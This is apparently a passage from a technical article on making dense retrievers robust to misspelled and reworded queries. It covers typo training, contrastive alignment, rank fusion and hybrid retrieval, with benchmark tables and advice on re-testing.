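| BERT, ordinary | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| BERT, typos added | 0.325 | 0.215 | 0.737 | 0.408 |
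| BERT, self-teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 0.725 | 0.433 |
| CharacterBERT, typos added | 0.331 | 0.251 | 0.713 | 0.443 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.706 | 0.473 |

Adding typos to the training queries produced most of the gain, and self-teaching added a little more. None of the methods lowered the score on correctly spelled MS MARCO queries. The best combination still lost 19% of its score to artificial typos, compared with 58% for ordinary BERT.

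CharacterBERT with self-teaching helped less with real typos than with artificial ones. On the TREC test sets from 2019 and 2020, it recovered 71% and 62% of the nDCG@10 that ordinary BERT lost to artificial typos. On the AOL queries, which had real typos, it recovered only 43%. That figure is a rough estimate from 60 queries, and AOL users may have searched for different things than Bing users. But the artificial typos in the test came from the same generator as those in training, which probably inflated the method's TREC scores. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also used one program to make both their training and test typos, although it included common human misspellings such as "comittee".

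Training each model took about a day on one graphics processor, and CharacterBERT added about a millisecond per query. Re-encoding the collection takes more work. Zhuang and Zuccon tried to avoid it by using CharacterBERT for queries and keeping BERT for passages, but the results were significantly worse.

If 10% of queries contain a typo, CharacterBERT with self-teaching averages 0.319 on MS MARCO, just below the Microsoft corrector's 0.322. The gap is much wider on the real typos (0.473 against 0.716). A good corrector is therefore the better first choice, and typo training is most useful where none is available or where queries must not leave the company's own servers. The two could also be combined, so that the retriever has to handle only the errors the corrector misses, but the 2022 study did not test this.

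### Pulling the vectors of two wordings together

Self-teaching compares the scores that two wordings give to passages. Contrastive alignment compares the vectors of the queries themselves. A typical loss is

loss = −log( exp(sim(q, q′)) / (exp(sim(q, q′)) + Σ exp(sim(q, n))) )

where q′ is a variation of q and the sum runs over unrelated queries n. The loss falls as q moves closer to its variation and further from the other queries. Without the unrelated queries, the model could reduce the loss by giving every query the same vector.

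Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added a contrastive loss to typo training in 2022. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) extends the idea to several misspellings of each query at once. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues, in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* (2023), introduced typos earlier, during pre-training, because the usual pre-training text is clean.

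The method also applies to changes other than typos. *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite each follow-up question so that it makes sense on its own, then trains the retriever to give the original conversation a vector close to that of the rewrite. The retriever can learn from the rewrites during training, so the rewriter doesn't have to run at every search. The retriever will also learn the rewriter's mistakes, so someone should check a sample of the rewrites before training.

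Training a retriever to be more robust can worsen its ordinary results. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) compares several training methods. Adversarial training, which trains the model on altered text designed to upset its rankings, gave the best robustness but poor effectiveness. Training with hard negatives (irrelevant passages that BM25 ranks highly) improved both. The researchers kept the amount of training data constant, so every altered example replaced an ordinary one, which may explain part of the loss. They disturbed documents and rankings, so the trade-off may differ for reworded queries. Zhuang and Zuccon's experiments with typo training showed no such trade-off on MS MARCO.

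### Prompts, fine-tuning and new models

Some retrievers based on language models take an instruction before each query. Hagen and colleagues tried changing this instruction to make E5-Mistral handle typos better, but none of the versions they tested was significantly better than the one the model's makers recommend. Instructions that worked well on the original queries also tended to work well on misspelled ones, which suggests that they improved retrieval in general.

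The researchers then trained two models on the variations from the Penha study. For E5-Mistral, they learned a set of numbers to replace the written prompt, and for CharacterBERT, they adjusted the model itself. On ANTIQUE, both models became more robust to misspellings, keywords, word order and paraphrases, but still lost a statistically significant amount of quality. Training on many kinds of variation therefore seems worthwhile but doesn't completely solve the problem.

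Training on typos alone is riskier, since it may leave other weaknesses in place, as CharacterBERT's trouble with keyword queries shows.

Replacing the retriever may be easier than training it. The general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested handle typos well, but they are dozens of times larger than CharacterBERT. Switching from BM25 to a dense retriever does not always help. In tests by Jang and colleagues, misspellings lowered the accuracy of QwQ with Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA by about 13 points with either BM25 or Contriever as the retriever.

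### Fusing the results of several wordings

A system can also search with several wordings and merge the lists. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) gives each document d the score

RRF(d) = Σᵣ wᵣ / (k + rankᵣ(d))

The sum runs over the lists that contain d, wᵣ is the weight of list r, and k is usually 60. RRF uses only ranks, so it can merge lists from systems whose scores are on different scales.

In this invented example, someone types "sydeny climate", and the system also searches for the corrected query and a paraphrase. All the weights are 1.

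| Document | Rank, as typed | Rank, corrected | Rank, paraphrase | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's climate | missing | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| Melbourne's climate | 1 | 4 | missing | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 |
| House prices in Sydney | missing | 2 | missing | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The right document wins narrowly. If the system added a second misspelled query that also ranked Melbourne first, Melbourne's score would rise to 0.0484, enough to win. With k at 60, agreement between lists counts for much more than a high rank in one. A document ranked 50th in two lists scores 0.0182, more than the 0.0164 for a document ranked first in only one. Fusion therefore helps when the wordings lead to different errors and does harm when several lead to the same error.

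Penha and colleagues fused the results of all their variations. The fused lists usually beat the individual variations but still scored 3% below the original query on TREC and 10% below it on ANTIQUE. Those averages cover seven rankers and hide larger losses for the stronger ones:

| Queries | BERT, TREC | T5, TREC | BERT, ANTIQUE | T5, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.421 | 0.334 |
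| All variations fused | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.318 | 0.273 |
| Paraphrases fused | 0.612 | 0.663 | 0.339 | 0.288 |
| Best single wording | 0.719 | 0.760 | 0.449 | 0.393 |

BERT's fused results on ANTIQUE were 25% worse than its original results. The fusion included misspelled queries, which a real system would never add on purpose, but BERT still lost 19% when the researchers fused only the paraphrases. The quality of the paraphrases may be the bigger problem, since half of the raw output from the paraphrase generators had failed the human check. Fluent rewrites from a current language model might do better.

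The last row shows the upper limit, which would require choosing the best wording for every query. RRF captured none of this possible gain for BERT or T5. Fusion is therefore more useful for protecting against a bad query than for improving a good one. Giving the user's own wording a larger weight limits the harm. Each added wording requires another search, and another round of re-ranking if the system fuses the lists at the end.

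### Combining words and vectors

Hybrid retrieval uses the same formula to merge a single query's results from a word-based retriever and a dense one. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature*, Prajapati, Atilla and Sac (2026) tested it on 171,332 scientific papers with 50 expert queries. Claude Sonnet rewrote each query in three styles: conversational, semi-technical with more medical terms, and keyword.

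The word-based retriever was SPLADE, which uses a neural network to weight words and add related ones, and the dense retriever was BGE. The hybrid took 50 results from each and gave BGE a weight of 0.6 and SPLADE 0.4. A fourth system, projection fusion, compressed the SPLADE vector, mixed it with the BGE vector and ran one search with the combined vector. The table gives nDCG@10 and how much it changed from the score with the original wording.

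| Style | Hybrid with RRF | BGE | SPLADE | Projection fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.828 | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.678 |
| Conversational | 0.763 (−7.9%) | 0.690 (−11.6%) | 0.704 (−2.3%) | 0.641 (−5.4%) |
| Semi-technical | 0.715 (−13.6%) | 0.703 (−9.9%) | 0.618 (−14.2%) | 0.621 (−8.4%) |
| Keywords | 0.808 (−2.4%) | 0.804 (+3.0%) | 0.732 (+1.6%) | 0.737 (+8.8%) |

No system was the steadiest for every query style. SPLADE lost least with conversational queries and most with semi-technical ones. The hybrid scored highest in every row, but semi-technical wording reduced its score by a larger percentage than BGE's. Its lead over BGE shrank from 0.048 to 0.012 with that wording because SPLADE contributed less. The hybrid is still the best choice of the four for users, since its lowest average, 0.715, is higher than any other system's lowest average.

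With only 50 queries, small differences in this table may be due to chance, and the study describes no human check of the rewrites. The hybrid was also slower because it needed two searches. Its response time on the expert queries averaged 1,271 milliseconds, compared with 847 for projection fusion.

Hybrid retrieval helps less with typos, which the COVID-19 study did not test. In Zhuang and Zuccon's 2022 experiments, typos cut BM25's score by about half and the ordinary BERT retriever's by more than half. Merging the two result lists can't restore a passage that is missing from both, so the system should correct the spelling before it searches.

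### Choosing a remedy

The right fix depends on which stage failed and what kind of wording caused the failure. Some fixes in this table have been tested directly, while those for names and keywords are reasonable first attempts with less evidence.

| Diagnosed failure | First remedy to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in common words remove passages from the candidates | A spelling corrector that uses context; otherwise, typo training with self-teaching | Changes to words that were already correct |
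| Typos in rare names | Search for both spellings, or compare letters with a list of known names | A confident change to another name |
| Synonyms or technical terms remove passages | Hybrid retrieval, then fusion with one or two checked paraphrases | Paraphrases that change the request |
| Follow-up questions lack context | Rewriting with the conversation included | Details that the user never gave |
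| Keyword queries do worse than full questions | Training on both forms, or a retriever that handles keywords better | Worse results on full questions |
| The re-ranker fails although the candidates are good | The corrected query for the re-ranker, or training it on variations | No help for passages that never reach it |
| Answers change although the passages stay the same | Changes to the language model or its prompt | Wasted work on the retriever |

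### Testing again after the repair

The repaired pipeline needs testing on the variations and on a large set of original queries, with the same documents and relevance judgements as before. On the 60 corrected AOL queries, CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored slightly lower than ordinary BERT, which could be chance or a real loss. The two scored equally on nearly 7,000 MS MARCO queries, which is much better evidence of how the remedy affects correct queries. It is best to decide beforehand how large a loss on correct queries would be acceptable, and to install the remedy only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss.

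The test variations should include kinds not used in training, and typos from real users or at least from a different generator. Names need their own group of test queries, because failures on a few misspelled names would barely change the overall average.

Only the query should change between the two runs, because rewording the stored passages as well can hide a drop in retrieval. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) describes a small add-on for a retriever, trained to keep out passages that closely resemble the right one but reverse its meaning. When the researchers reworded 194 legal queries and the stored passages in the same way, the right passage reached the top ten in 98% of cases. When they reworded only the queries, as a user would, the figure fell to 79%. The add-on still kept the reversed passage out of the top ten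 in all but one case, so testing that feature alone would not have revealed the loss.
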